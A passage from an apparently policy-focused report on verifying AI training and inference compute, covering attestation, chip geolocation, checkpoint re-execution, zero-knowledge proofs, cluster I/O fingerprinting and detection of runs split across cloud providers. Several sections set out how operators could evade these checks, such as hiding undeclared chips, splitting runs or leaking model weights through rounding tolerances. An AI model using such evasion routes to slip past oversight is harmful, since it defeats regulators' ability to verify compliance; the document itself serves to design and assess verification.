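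ETSI also recommends that platforms be able to send logs to a trusted third party, mainly for sites that are short of storage. If the verifier were that third party and received the logs as the platform wrote them, the operator could not change an old entry unnoticed, though it could still write a false one.

The specification also recommends a service for a model's bill of materials, which lists what went into the model, such as its training data and any earlier model it started from. The developer or its software submits the information, and the platform returns a signed proof. The signature shows that nobody has changed an entry since the platform received it, but the entry may have been false when it was submitted. ETSI leaves the format of the proof for later and says it needs more research and standardisation before such lists can be widely used. Until then, two compliant platforms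 could issue proofs that need different programs to read. ETSI also warns that a detailed list would help attackers, and suggests keeping sensitive items in a restricted part of the list.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working system that doesn't rely on the developer's description of how a model was trained. The developer uploads a model, a dataset and settings, and the platform does the training itself. It hashes the input and output files, records the software environment and signs the list, which follows CycloneDX, an existing format for such inventories. Anyone with the platform's public key can then check a file against the list.

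The team tested the system on a machine with one consumer graphics card. Producing the record took just under 0.4 seconds on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Hashing a leading developer's data would take far longer, but still very little compared with a training run of several months.

Users can't run their own code on the platform, which offers only a few approved kinds of training with TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Leading AI companies write their own training code and change it constantly, so they would not accept these limits. The method also requires trusting whoever runs the platform and holds its signing key. An ordinary cloud provider running it would be signing evidence about itself. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

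They avoided trusted execution environments because of their cost, dependence on particular hardware and past security flaws, but they think adding them later could let developers use more of their own code. They describe an existing tool, AICert, that ties the training settings, data and finished weights to hardware measurements taken as the machine starts. This is close to what a training record needs, but AICert only supports fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) inside one fixed software package.

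### Where the chip is

Attestation can also help show where a chip is. In the delay-based method that Avellar and Grunewald describe, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The signature shows the reply came from that chip, not from a stand-in closer to the server.

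Internet traffic is slower than light in a vacuum and rarely takes the shortest route, so a regulator might assume that a two-millisecond reply came from much nearer than 300 kilometres. An owner with a fast private line could then make a distant chip look closer than it is. Owners can also slow replies to hide a chip's position, but a regulator can require a prompt answer and treat a slow one as a failed check. A more serious risk is that someone takes over a landmark and falsifies its timings. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near countries with a high risk of smuggling, and would use their proposed chip registry to tie each chip to a site.

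They estimate that changes to chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with chip makers' profits. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would require location checks on exported advanced chips but does not specify the technique.

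The method works only when a chip is running and connected, so it can't check chips in transit or in a warehouse. For compute oversight, it would be mainly useful for checking an inventory between inspections. The dummy servers in the Super Micro smuggling case, for example, could not have signed a reply. But a chip in its expected location would send the same reply even if it were training a model for a customer on another continent.

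### What cloud providers still control

Confidential computing is supposed to free customers from having to trust their cloud provider. Eisoldt and colleagues used their taxonomy of attestation features to test this on Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud as the services stood in early 2025. In every service they examined, the provider still controlled something that customers could not check.

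| Service and processor | Report straight from the hardware | Firmware measurement that outsiders can reproduce | What the customer has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machine, AMD | No | No | Microsoft's firmware, and a software layer between the machine and the hardware |
| Azure containers (packaged applications), AMD | Yes | No | Microsoft's operating system and the program that enforces the customer's rules |
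| AWS virtual machine, AMD | Yes | Yes | The operating system, which Amazon's tools modify and the report does not measure |
| Google virtual machine, AMD | Yes | No | Google's firmware, and an operating system that the report does not measure |
| Google virtual machine, Intel | Yes | No | Google's firmware, which measures the software that loads after it |

If firmware is open source, an outsider can build it and calculate the hash that the attestation report should contain. If it is closed, the outsider has to trust the hash that the provider publishes.

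Azure's virtual machines also fail at the first step of attestation. Microsoft's software layer requests a report when the machine starts and gives customers who ask later a saved copy, which can't include a new nonce. Microsoft's attestation service will put a customer's nonce into the result it issues, but this only shows that the result is new. The evidence behind it may be weeks old.

AWS's attestation reports have a different weakness for counting machines. They are signed with a key that AMD assigns to the cloud provider, which lets customers' work move between servers. A report shows that a genuine AMD processor at AWS signed it, but not which one, so a verifier could not tell whether two reports came from two processors or one.

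Eisoldt and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps, including laws that can force providers to hand over data, the technical difficulty of letting customers supply their own firmware, and customers who worry more about each other than about the provider. They conclude that the services are, strictly speaking, superfluous, which is reasonable for a customer whose only aim is to keep the provider out. The gaps matter less to a regulator that trusts the provider and is checking one of its customers, but much more if the provider is training its own model. The study covered ordinary server processors, so attestation on AI chips may be better or worse. Microsoft was already developing an open-source version of its software layer.

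The study left out Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, another protected environment, because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider. Google and Amazon would be in the same position with their own AI chips, because the company under inspection would design the chip, create or commission its keys and vouch for the result. A verifier would need some other reason to trust the keys, such as the presence of an independent observer at the factory when the keys are installed.

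Operators also have physical access to the machines, and known physical attacks can extract signing keys from some trusted hardware. This is one reason researchers are working on proofs that do not need a trusted chip.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Even a valid signature may reveal little about what the chips are computing. Most developers train with general-purpose software that loads their own code after it starts. The hash of that software is the same whether the chips are training a small image classifier or a leading model. Measuring the developer's code too would not help much, because the code is secret and changes daily, so nobody outside the company could publish reference values for it.

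Attesting only a small metering program that runs beneath the developer's software would be more practical. Its publisher could release the source code, and everyone could agree on the program's correct hash. The program would count chip-hours and operations, and record a hash of each job without revealing its contents. This would work only if the developer's software cannot use the chips without going through the meter, which is hard to ensure on a machine built to run at full speed.

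The remaining gap is undeclared chips, which produce no signed evidence. An operator could provide valid evidence for 5,000 chips while training its model on 20,000 others. The verifier can challenge every chip in its inventory at random times, but it needs other means to find chips that are not listed there.

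## Checking declared work without trusting the operator

A facility that both sides trust can check declared work by repeating part of a training run and comparing the results. This method, called re-execution, does not rely on the operator's meters or signing keys, but it needs chips that give the same answer every time, and AI chips often do not. It also tests only the work that the operator has declared, so some researchers would add devices that monitor the cluster's network for signs of undeclared work.

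### Repeating a sample of the run

Developers already save checkpoints during training in case a machine fails. Re-execution uses them in five steps.

1. Before the run, the developer hashes its code, settings, training data and starting weights, and sends the hashes to the verifier. This commits the developer to those files without revealing them.
2. During the run, the developer hashes every checkpoint and sends those hashes too. The work between two checkpoints is a segment.
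3. Once the verifier has the hashes, it picks some segments at random.
4. The developer loads the code, the data and the opening checkpoint of each chosen segment into a facility that both sides trust, which checks them against the hashes.
5. The facility runs the segment and compares its result with the hash of the next checkpoint.

An operator that had secretly trained a second model would need to account for the missing chip-hours. It could add segments to the record that never took place, each ending in an invented checkpoint. The facility would expose any of these that the verifier happened to pick, because the declared code and data would not produce the invented checkpoint. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier picks k segments independently, then:

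chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| False share of segments | Segments checked | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 96% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3,200 | 96% |

For a given fraction of faked segments, the number of checks needed does not depend on the length of the run, so checking takes a smaller share of the compute as runs grow. If an operator hides a run of 10^25 FLOP inside the records of a declared run of 10^26, it has to fake about a tenth of the segments, and 30 checks would probably catch it.

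Sampling is much worse at finding a small change. If one segment in 1,000 is false, 30 checks have a 3 per cent chance of including it. This hardly matters for a limit on compute, because a single segment accounts for only a thousandth of the run. It matters more for rules about training data. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

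A correct result also doesn't show how long the work took. A developer could do everything it declared, overstate the hours, and use the extra time to train another model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore pairs re-execution with power sensors, so that the verifier can check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the site appears to have done. The facility could also measure the energy used by the repeated work to tighten the limits derived from power readings. However, Kimpson and colleagues note that no verifier can do this today, and that the facility's chips, firmware and cooling would differ somewhat from the operator's.

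### Why the same work gives different answers

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips split each long sum among many small processors, and different types of chip split it differently. Software may also change the split when the size of the job changes.

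Some programs give different results from run to run on a single chip, because they add partial results in whatever order the processors finish. *DASH* (2026) compared ten identical backward passes and found that the largest deviation in the gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight changes, averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005. With software that fixed the order, the deviation was zero.

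Small numerical differences rarely matter to the developer, but one changed digit gives a completely different hash. An early scheme called proof of learning instead compared weights within a tolerance, but other researchers later showed how to forge records that passed.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for an auditor to rerun training on a different type of GPU and match the trainer's results exactly. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most of the differences between chips. Occasionally two chips' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs which way it rounded in the close cases and the auditor rounds the same way. This gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for ResNet-50, an image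 classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

They also described how to settle a dispute when an auditor repeats a whole run and gets a different model. Both sides arrange their checkpoint hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the ones below it, up to a single hash at the top. By comparing hashes from the top down, they find the first checkpoint where they disagree. In a run of 80,000 steps with a hash for each, this takes at most 17 comparisons. A judge then needs to repeat only the disputed step.

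### Exact reruns of larger models

OPEN-1B, from September 2026, is probably the largest test of exact re-execution so far. Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of untrusted GPUs, trained this language model of 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s for about 28 days. It published a hash for every step, a checkpoint every 100 steps, all the training data, and a program that repeats any step on a single Nvidia GPU, ordinary processor or Apple computer. All of these machines add numbers in the same fixed order, and where their capabilities differ, Gensyn makes them all match the least capable. For example, Apple's GPUs treat very small numbers as zero, so the other machines must do the same.

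On the full cluster, training was 5.2 times slower than with ordinary software, not counting hashing, which added about six seconds per step. At that rate, a 90-day run would take more than 15 months. The run was also small, using about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a two-thousandth of the EU threshold, as estimated from the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report.

Two months later, *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) reported a method with much lower overhead for training with 4-bit numbers, which newer Nvidia and AMD chips support. The products of these numbers have so few digits that the chip's running total usually has room for every digit. Similarly, the three-digit machine above would get 100.8 in any order if it kept four digits. CertiSum checks whether each sum is exact and recalculates those that aren't with slower arithmetic. When the team trained a model of 8 billion weights for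 200 steps, AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200 gave identical results.

Exactness added 12 to 61 per cent, depending on the model, to the time of ordinary 4-bit training at the larger input sizes tested. This was still faster than the team's 16-bit training. But the test ran for only 200 steps, and the method helps only developers who are willing to train in 4 bits.

A verifier that owns the same type of chip as the operator can avoid most of this overhead. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that making training repeatable on identical hardware slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model of 7 billion weights on eight H100s. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes software that makes training and inference repeatable with minimal slowdown. Developers already want repeatable results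 because they help them find bugs. A trusted facility stocked with the operator's type of chip therefore looks more practical than reruns on any machine. To check one of Google's own runs on TPUs, though, the verifier would have to get the chips from Google.

Software may remove the need for matching chips when checking inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) presents a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In tests on the main parts of a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced the chips' results bit for bit. The operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips handled together at each step. Imitation is slow, but a verifier would only check a sample. Based on Cankaya's estimates, checking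 3,200 answers a day from a model with 100 billion active weights would take at least 30 server processors. The program doesn't cover the backward pass, so it can't check training.

Perfect repeatability can also hide false declarations. With ordinary software, rounding errors depend on the chip type and the number of requests in a batch, so a rerun can reveal that an operator misstated either. Software that gives the same answer under all conditions removes that evidence, and an operator could add undeclared requests to a batch without changing the declared results. Cankaya suggests that rules could require operators to use software whose results depend on whatever the verifier wants to check. That would make reruns more informative but harder to match.

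The alternative is to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation. If two parties disagree, they narrow the dispute to one operation. They then test that operation against a mathematical limit on rounding error, or put it to a committee vote if the limit is too loose. Tolerances work with existing chips and software, but a cheat can hide small changes within them.

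### Explaining what leaves the cluster

Reruns can't show that the chips did nothing else. Another approach is to make secret work useless by stopping its results from getting out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, would isolate the operator's machines so that all their traffic passes through the verifier's device, which records hashes of the encrypted traffic. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for a hidden message.

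The paper offers three ways to repeat the computation without exposing secrets. The operator can repeat it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can repeat it inside an enclosure that the operator controls, or the operator can supply a cryptographic proof. The paper describes a planned prototype but has no test results yet.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a more detailed design for such a device. Optical splitters copy the light in the data centre's fibres, so each side can check the other's equipment and neither has to trust a processor the other supplied. The device overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden signal with random numbers that both sides generate together. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries no signal, and hashes their contents. The verifier receives only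 the hashes. If it later asks about one, the operator sends the underlying data to a trusted facility, which repeats the calculation and checks that it produces the same stream of packets.

Storage would be affordable. For 100,000 chips answering customers' questions for a year, the paper estimates that the operator would keep at most 1,260 petabytes of data, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. The verifier would keep up to 200 petabytes of hashes.

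The remaining weakness is that if a rerun has to tolerate small rounding differences, the operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing among the outputs that would pass. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring reruns to match exactly would nearly close this channel. Other channels are far smaller. For example, an operator that signalled by faking hardware failures could send only about a kilobit a day.

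Nobody has built the device, though most of its components are in commercial use. It works only if data can leave the building solely through the network cables, so someone has to guard against radio transmitters and signals sent through the power supply. The paper assumes a cluster that serves customers, whereas a training cluster has little to send out until the model is finished. Taps on the cables inside the cluster would capture the training traffic, but the paper leaves their design to later work. Like Kimpson's power monitor, the design suits a treaty better than a public cloud, where all customers would have to keep records that could explain all the data they sent out.

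### Proving a calculation instead of repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a calculation is correct, without revealing anything else about it. The operator produces the proof, and the verifier can check it without trusted hardware, the model's weights or a facility for reruns. However, producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

In November 2026 Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Producing a proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking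 the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. The team can't promise that its paper, its formally proved protocol and its code describe the same system.

At those prices, nobody will prove every reply, but an operator could prove a random sample. One H100 running FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, so it would take a little over eight hours to prove 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens each. If 0.1 per cent of all records were false, the sampling formula gives a 96 per cent chance of detecting at least one with a sample of that size.

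Sampling also works within a single reply. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) splits the calculation behind an answer from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 into 163 chunks, commits to all of them and proves five. The verifier's check takes 46 seconds. If one chunk is false, the five samples have a 3 per cent chance of including it, but an operator that cheated on one chunk in every answer would have a 96 per cent chance of being caught within 100 answers. The operator's side is still slow, because the proof depends on a record of the inference, which took the system 13.5 hours to produce for a single inference.

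FlashProve covers inference only, and training is harder because a proof must also cover the backward pass and weight updates over the whole run. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design for training that avoids proving everything. The developer commits to its model design, data and starting weights. During training, each chip hashes some of its intermediate results, while taps on the network hash the messages between machines. An auditor then picks a step, the developer repeats it, and a proof shows that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match both sets of hashes. The system could also prove throughout a run that the compute used so far was below a legal threshold.

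The proposal estimates that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months, until about the middle of 2029, and would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. An earlier estimate was that proving a whole run would multiply the cost by about 500,000. The two figures aren't comparable, because the new one relies on sampling and leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. The proposal lists 13 unsolved problems. It also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models are of that type, so the first version would miss much of what a regulator cares about.

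### Which checks need equipment on site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough to check compliance. The table shows how much of each layer a software interface could handle.

| Layer | How it works | Needed on site | What an interface could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips attest to their software and log what they do | Nothing extra, unless insecure chips need replacing | Requests and signed reports |
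| Network taps | Devices record data moving between chips, for comparison with declared work | Taps on the cables, and protection against tampering | Hashes and challenges |
| Analogue sensors | Sensors estimate total computing, and re-execution tests the declared part | Sensors, and probably a separate trusted cluster | Checkpoint hashes, chosen segments and results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Nothing | Nothing |
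| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Access to staff | Nothing |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for violations by their own means | Nothing | Nothing |

The network and sensor layers need new equipment on site. The trusted cluster might not have to be in the operator's building, but developers would probably want it there because it handles their weights and data. Proofs like FlashProve's fit a software interface best, because the operator can produce them on ordinary GPUs and send them as files. However, the proposed version for training also needs taps.

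Finding undeclared data centres depends mostly on staff and intelligence agencies, and governments could use these verification layers soonest. According to the report, operators will probably be able to get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until much more research is done.

### What a standard would have to fix in advance

A standard needs exact rules for hashing, because two honest parties can compute different hashes for the same model. A large model's weights are spread over thousands of chips, and the hash depends on the order in which the software collects them. Gensyn dealt with a similar problem in training data by defining one order for all the data, regardless of the number of machines.

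The choice of hash function also affects later proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use SHA-256, a widely used function, for network traffic, but Poseidon for the results inside the chips because their proof system handles it directly. A regulator that allowed only SHA-256 today might make later proofs require more computation.

A hash can also cover too little data. If each hash covered only one token of a chatbot's reply, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and read customers' conversations by looking up the matches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* suggests putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over many packets.

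The interval between checkpoints affects how much data must be stored and how much computation a rerun takes. Suppose a developer trains a model with 405 billion weights for 100,000 steps. Each checkpoint takes about 4 terabytes if it stores the weights and the optimiser's running averages, which are needed to calculate the next update, in the formats that OPEN-1B used.

| Checkpoint every | Storage for the run | Hard drives at €500 per 28 TB | Computing for 30 reruns |
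|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 405 petabytes | €7.2 million | 0.03% of the run |
| 10 steps | 40 petabytes | €720,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 steps | 4 petabytes | €72,000 | 3% |

If the run costs $100 million, the reruns cost about $3 million with a checkpoint every 100 steps and $300,000 with one every ten. Saving every ten steps is therefore the cheapest of the three options, at roughly $1 million in total, excluding backup copies and any slowdown from saving so often.

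The standard must also specify how long operators keep the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping every step's weights for only the latest 100 steps. If each step takes 30 seconds, an auditor has 50 minutes to request the weights from a given step. After that, an auditor would need permanent checkpoints and enough recorded detail to rerun the steps that followed them.

Sampling rules should stop either side from influencing which segments are checked. The verifier should sign for the last hash before anyone reveals the random numbers that pick the segments, and both sides could contribute to those numbers. Samples should also be proportional to compute, as in Dean and Larsen's proposal for company disclosures. Missing data needs a strict rule too, because a dishonest operator allowed to lose 1 per cent of its checkpoints without penalty would discard the false ones. Srivastava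 and colleagues count a trainer that fails to answer in time as having failed the audit.

Finally, a standard has to define what counts as a match. Requiring identical results is simple, but it would punish honest operators whose software isn't repeatable. In the *Seal, Then Sample* tests, a GPU that repeated the same inference gave the same tokens in only 16 of 20 tries. A regulator that wants exact matches must therefore require repeatable software, preferably software that anyone can inspect. Gensyn's library of repeatable operations is proprietary, which would be awkward in a public standard. If the regulator allows tolerances instead, it should set them for each operation and type of chip, and publish how much a dishonest operator could hide within them. Under either rule, an operator should get a second rerun on a different machine before a mismatch counts against it, because chips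 sometimes make mistakes.

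## Joining records when a run is split across providers

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose 10,000 H100s perform 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, rents a third of the chips from each of three cloud providers. Each provider accurately records about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so none of them has a reason to report the job. The developer's legal duty still depends on the whole run, but a regulator has to rely on the developer to report the run's total compute.

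The evidence appears only when someone adds up records that competing companies hold separately, so a better meter or a stronger signature at any one provider would not reveal it. This is the best argument for a common interface, because records that count different things cannot be added up.

Developers also have innocent reasons to use several providers. Often no single provider has enough spare chips, so a regulator that treated every such customer as a suspect would mostly investigate ordinary business.

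### What the records need in common

To join the records, providers have to identify the customer in the same way. A developer might appear as Example Labs Ltd at one provider, as an Irish subsidiary at another and as the client of a reseller at a third. Usage records could include the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies companies in financial transactions, though this would only partly solve the problem.

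The records also have to cover the same periods. If one provider reports by calendar month and another by contract, a verifier can't tell whether two jobs overlapped or followed each other. Daily totals in a single time zone would be a simple fix. The verifier would also have to keep these totals for a year or two, because a developer can stop a run at a checkpoint and continue it later with another provider.

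A shared job identifier would distinguish one large run split across providers from several small runs. The developer would assign each training run a number and give it to every provider involved. A dishonest developer could give three providers three different numbers, but it would then have made false statements to three companies, which is easier to prosecute than saying nothing.

Finally, someone has to add up the records. Choosing who does this is the most contentious part, because they may learn a good deal about companies' business.

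### Checking who the customer is

Matching fails if a provider accepts whatever name the customer types in. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make cloud providers identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify theirs. The provider would collect a company's registered name and address, proof of incorporation, tax number, and the names of its directors and board members. It would check these details against government registries and ask what the computing is for and whether the customer sublets any of it.

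The most useful details for joining records are those of a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The US Treasury's definition covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. Providers would record each owner's aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. If one person controls three companies with unrelated names, and each rents chips from a different provider, a verifier would find the link in the ownership fields.

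Customers can hide behind shell companies, as they do in banking. Egan and Heim expected some help from a US rule requiring companies to report their owners from January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers would have to gather more of this information themselves. Egan and Heim also suggest that a government team investigate and spot-check the few companies that rent very large clusters.

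Egan and Heim propose that providers set warnings at fractions of the threshold, such as 50 and 80 per cent, because nobody knows in advance exactly how much compute a project will use. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access.

In the three-provider example, each provider's share is 90 per cent of the threshold, so both warnings would go off at all three, but late. Each provider's count reaches 50 per cent on day 50, whereas the run as a whole passes 10^25 FLOP on day 33. With six providers, each share would be 45 per cent and no warning would go off. The warnings are still useful as a prompt to compare records, since a customer that stops at 90 per cent is unusual. Egan and Heim expect most customers to finish far below or far above the threshold.

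Avellar and Grunewald propose a standard, machine-readable form for customer checks on chip buyers that would also suit cloud customers. It includes the customer's identity, owners, corporate affiliations, sites and intended use, the results of sanctions screening, and any warning signs and how the seller resolved them. The regulator's software would compare the forms with sales records and flag any large buyer without one. A compute regulator could compare them with usage records in the same way. Avellar and Grunewald warn that commercial screening services depend on their data, which may not include a well-hidden owner.

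### Looking for the pieces

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, set out a method for finding split runs. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a leading training run.
- Providers can measure each job's total FLOP, the bandwidth between its machines, and the data it sends and receives.
- Providers know who their customers are.
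- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- Developers want a new model within about 18 months.

They would count the method as a success if evading it delayed a model by three years or more, since the model would be out of date by then.

The provider first compares each job's total FLOP, speed and bandwidth between machines with set limits. If all three exceed their limits, or the customer declares the job as training, the provider labels it "training". If only one or two do, the provider labels it "potentially training". The FLOP limit is far below the legal threshold in order to catch fragments of larger runs. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

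The next stage adds up the compute used by each customer's suspicious jobs across all providers. It combines jobs that run one after another, but combines jobs that run at the same time only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to reach it within a few years, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

This method would catch the three-provider run if the three clusters exchanged enough data. If the first limit were 10^23 FLOP, to match the EU's lower threshold, each third of the run would be far above it. The method would then add the thirds up to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP and flag the customer. Seferis and Fist also make a good argument that disguising a job wouldn't help. A developer can add fake activity, but it can't remove the computation that training needs, so no disguise would bring the total FLOP below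 the limit.

Seferis and Fist argued for the method on paper and did not test it on real or simulated records. It starts from a known customer identity, so it begins after the hardest matching is finished. Some of its rules also look too broad for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer would need about 10^17 FLOP/s to reach that total in three years, or roughly 300 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation. Taken literally, the speed rule would put any customer with a suspicious job of that size on the inspection list, even if the job lasted only a week. They accept false alarms because few companies can afford to train a leading model, but that reason is weaker here because many companies can afford 300 H100s.

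The rule for jobs that follow one another has a similar problem. It doesn't check whether one job continues another, so a company that trains ten unrelated models of 10^24 FLOP each would look the same as one that trains a single model in ten pieces. A training record would need hashes of the starting and finished weights, which could distinguish the two cases. A verifier could request the hashes only after the totals gave it reason to check.

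Assuming fewer than ten providers is reasonable for the largest runs, but each third of the example run needs only about 3,300 H100s, which far more than ten companies can rent out.

### How well training works over slow links

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would miss a run whose parts hardly need to exchange data. They thought such a run unlikely, partly because the published experiments had used models of no more than a billion weights on four small servers, but larger experiments have followed.

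*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run over several distant sites. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were both trained across more than one data centre, though neither company has published the distances between its sites. In decentralised training, independent participants contribute chips over the internet, and nobody is fully in charge.

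Both rely on the same technique. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without exchanging results, then sends out only the change in its weights. The sites merge the changes and continue training. Some versions also compress the changes heavily.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained over the internet by December 2025 had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. INTELLECT-1, for example, has 10 billion weights and took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute for internet-trained models was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. At those rates, internet-trained models would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that these projects will find enough chips to sustain that growth.

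*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave at any time. The model scored 67.1 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's conventionally trained Llama 2 model of similar size from 2023, but did worse on some other tests. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated from the number of weights and tokens, or about a twentieth of the EU threshold.

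A month later, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) described how Google DeepMind trained a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can supply. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), found that models of up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. The sites could use different generations of chip, and the run continued when a site dropped out.

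All these runs are much smaller than the three-provider example, so nobody has publicly shown that it would work. It has a big advantage over the volunteer projects, though, because it needs only three sites and model quality falls as sites are added. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and with 10,000 sites a developer would need about six times as much compute. The same trend implies that a developer using three sites would need only about a quarter more. Many developers would accept that increase to get more chips, and one that wanted to avoid a threshold might too.

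Developers may also have less reason to spread runs across sites than these results suggest. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a 10-gigawatt run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

Newer training methods make it harder to choose a threshold for the traffic test. Lidin and colleagues compressed each update more than 146-fold and sent one only every 30 steps, which cut the data exchanged roughly 4,400-fold compared with sending full updates at every step. Seferis and Fist expected a 1,000-fold reduction to remain easy to see. With Lidin and colleagues' settings, each update was about 2 gigabytes, and a limit low enough to flag transfers of that size would also flag backups and dataset downloads. Regular timing could still reveal the run, although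 INTELLECT-1's participants synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably disguise the pattern. Links that pass through a third party would be even harder to spot, since no provider would see its customer's machines contacting another provider's.

The traffic test matters less when a run is split in time, because the developer only has to move a checkpoint from one provider to the next and can train normally at each. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and cheapest form of splitting. Slow links don't prevent it, so a verifier would have to rely on customer matching and on the hashes of the weights.

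The Covenant project also shows a limit of customer matching. Its participants were separate parties with separate hardware, so adding up each customer's jobs would have made them look like small, unrelated customers. This did no harm because the project was public and published its checkpoints. A private consortium could split a run in the same way, and only a truthful job identifier would connect the pieces.

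### Where to add the totals

The simplest arrangement is a central register. Every provider sends its usage records above some minimum size to a regulator or treaty body, which matches records from the same customer and adds up the FLOP. No provider sees another's records, and one organisation is responsible for mistakes. US banks already report to a body of this kind, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

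A register would put the details of every large training run in one place, making it a tempting target for theft. Ansari adds that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse such a database, and that European data protection law complicates sending customers' details to the United States. Seferis and Fist suggest using codes in place of legal names. That helps only if all providers use the same code for the same customer, so someone still has to keep the key that links codes to customers.

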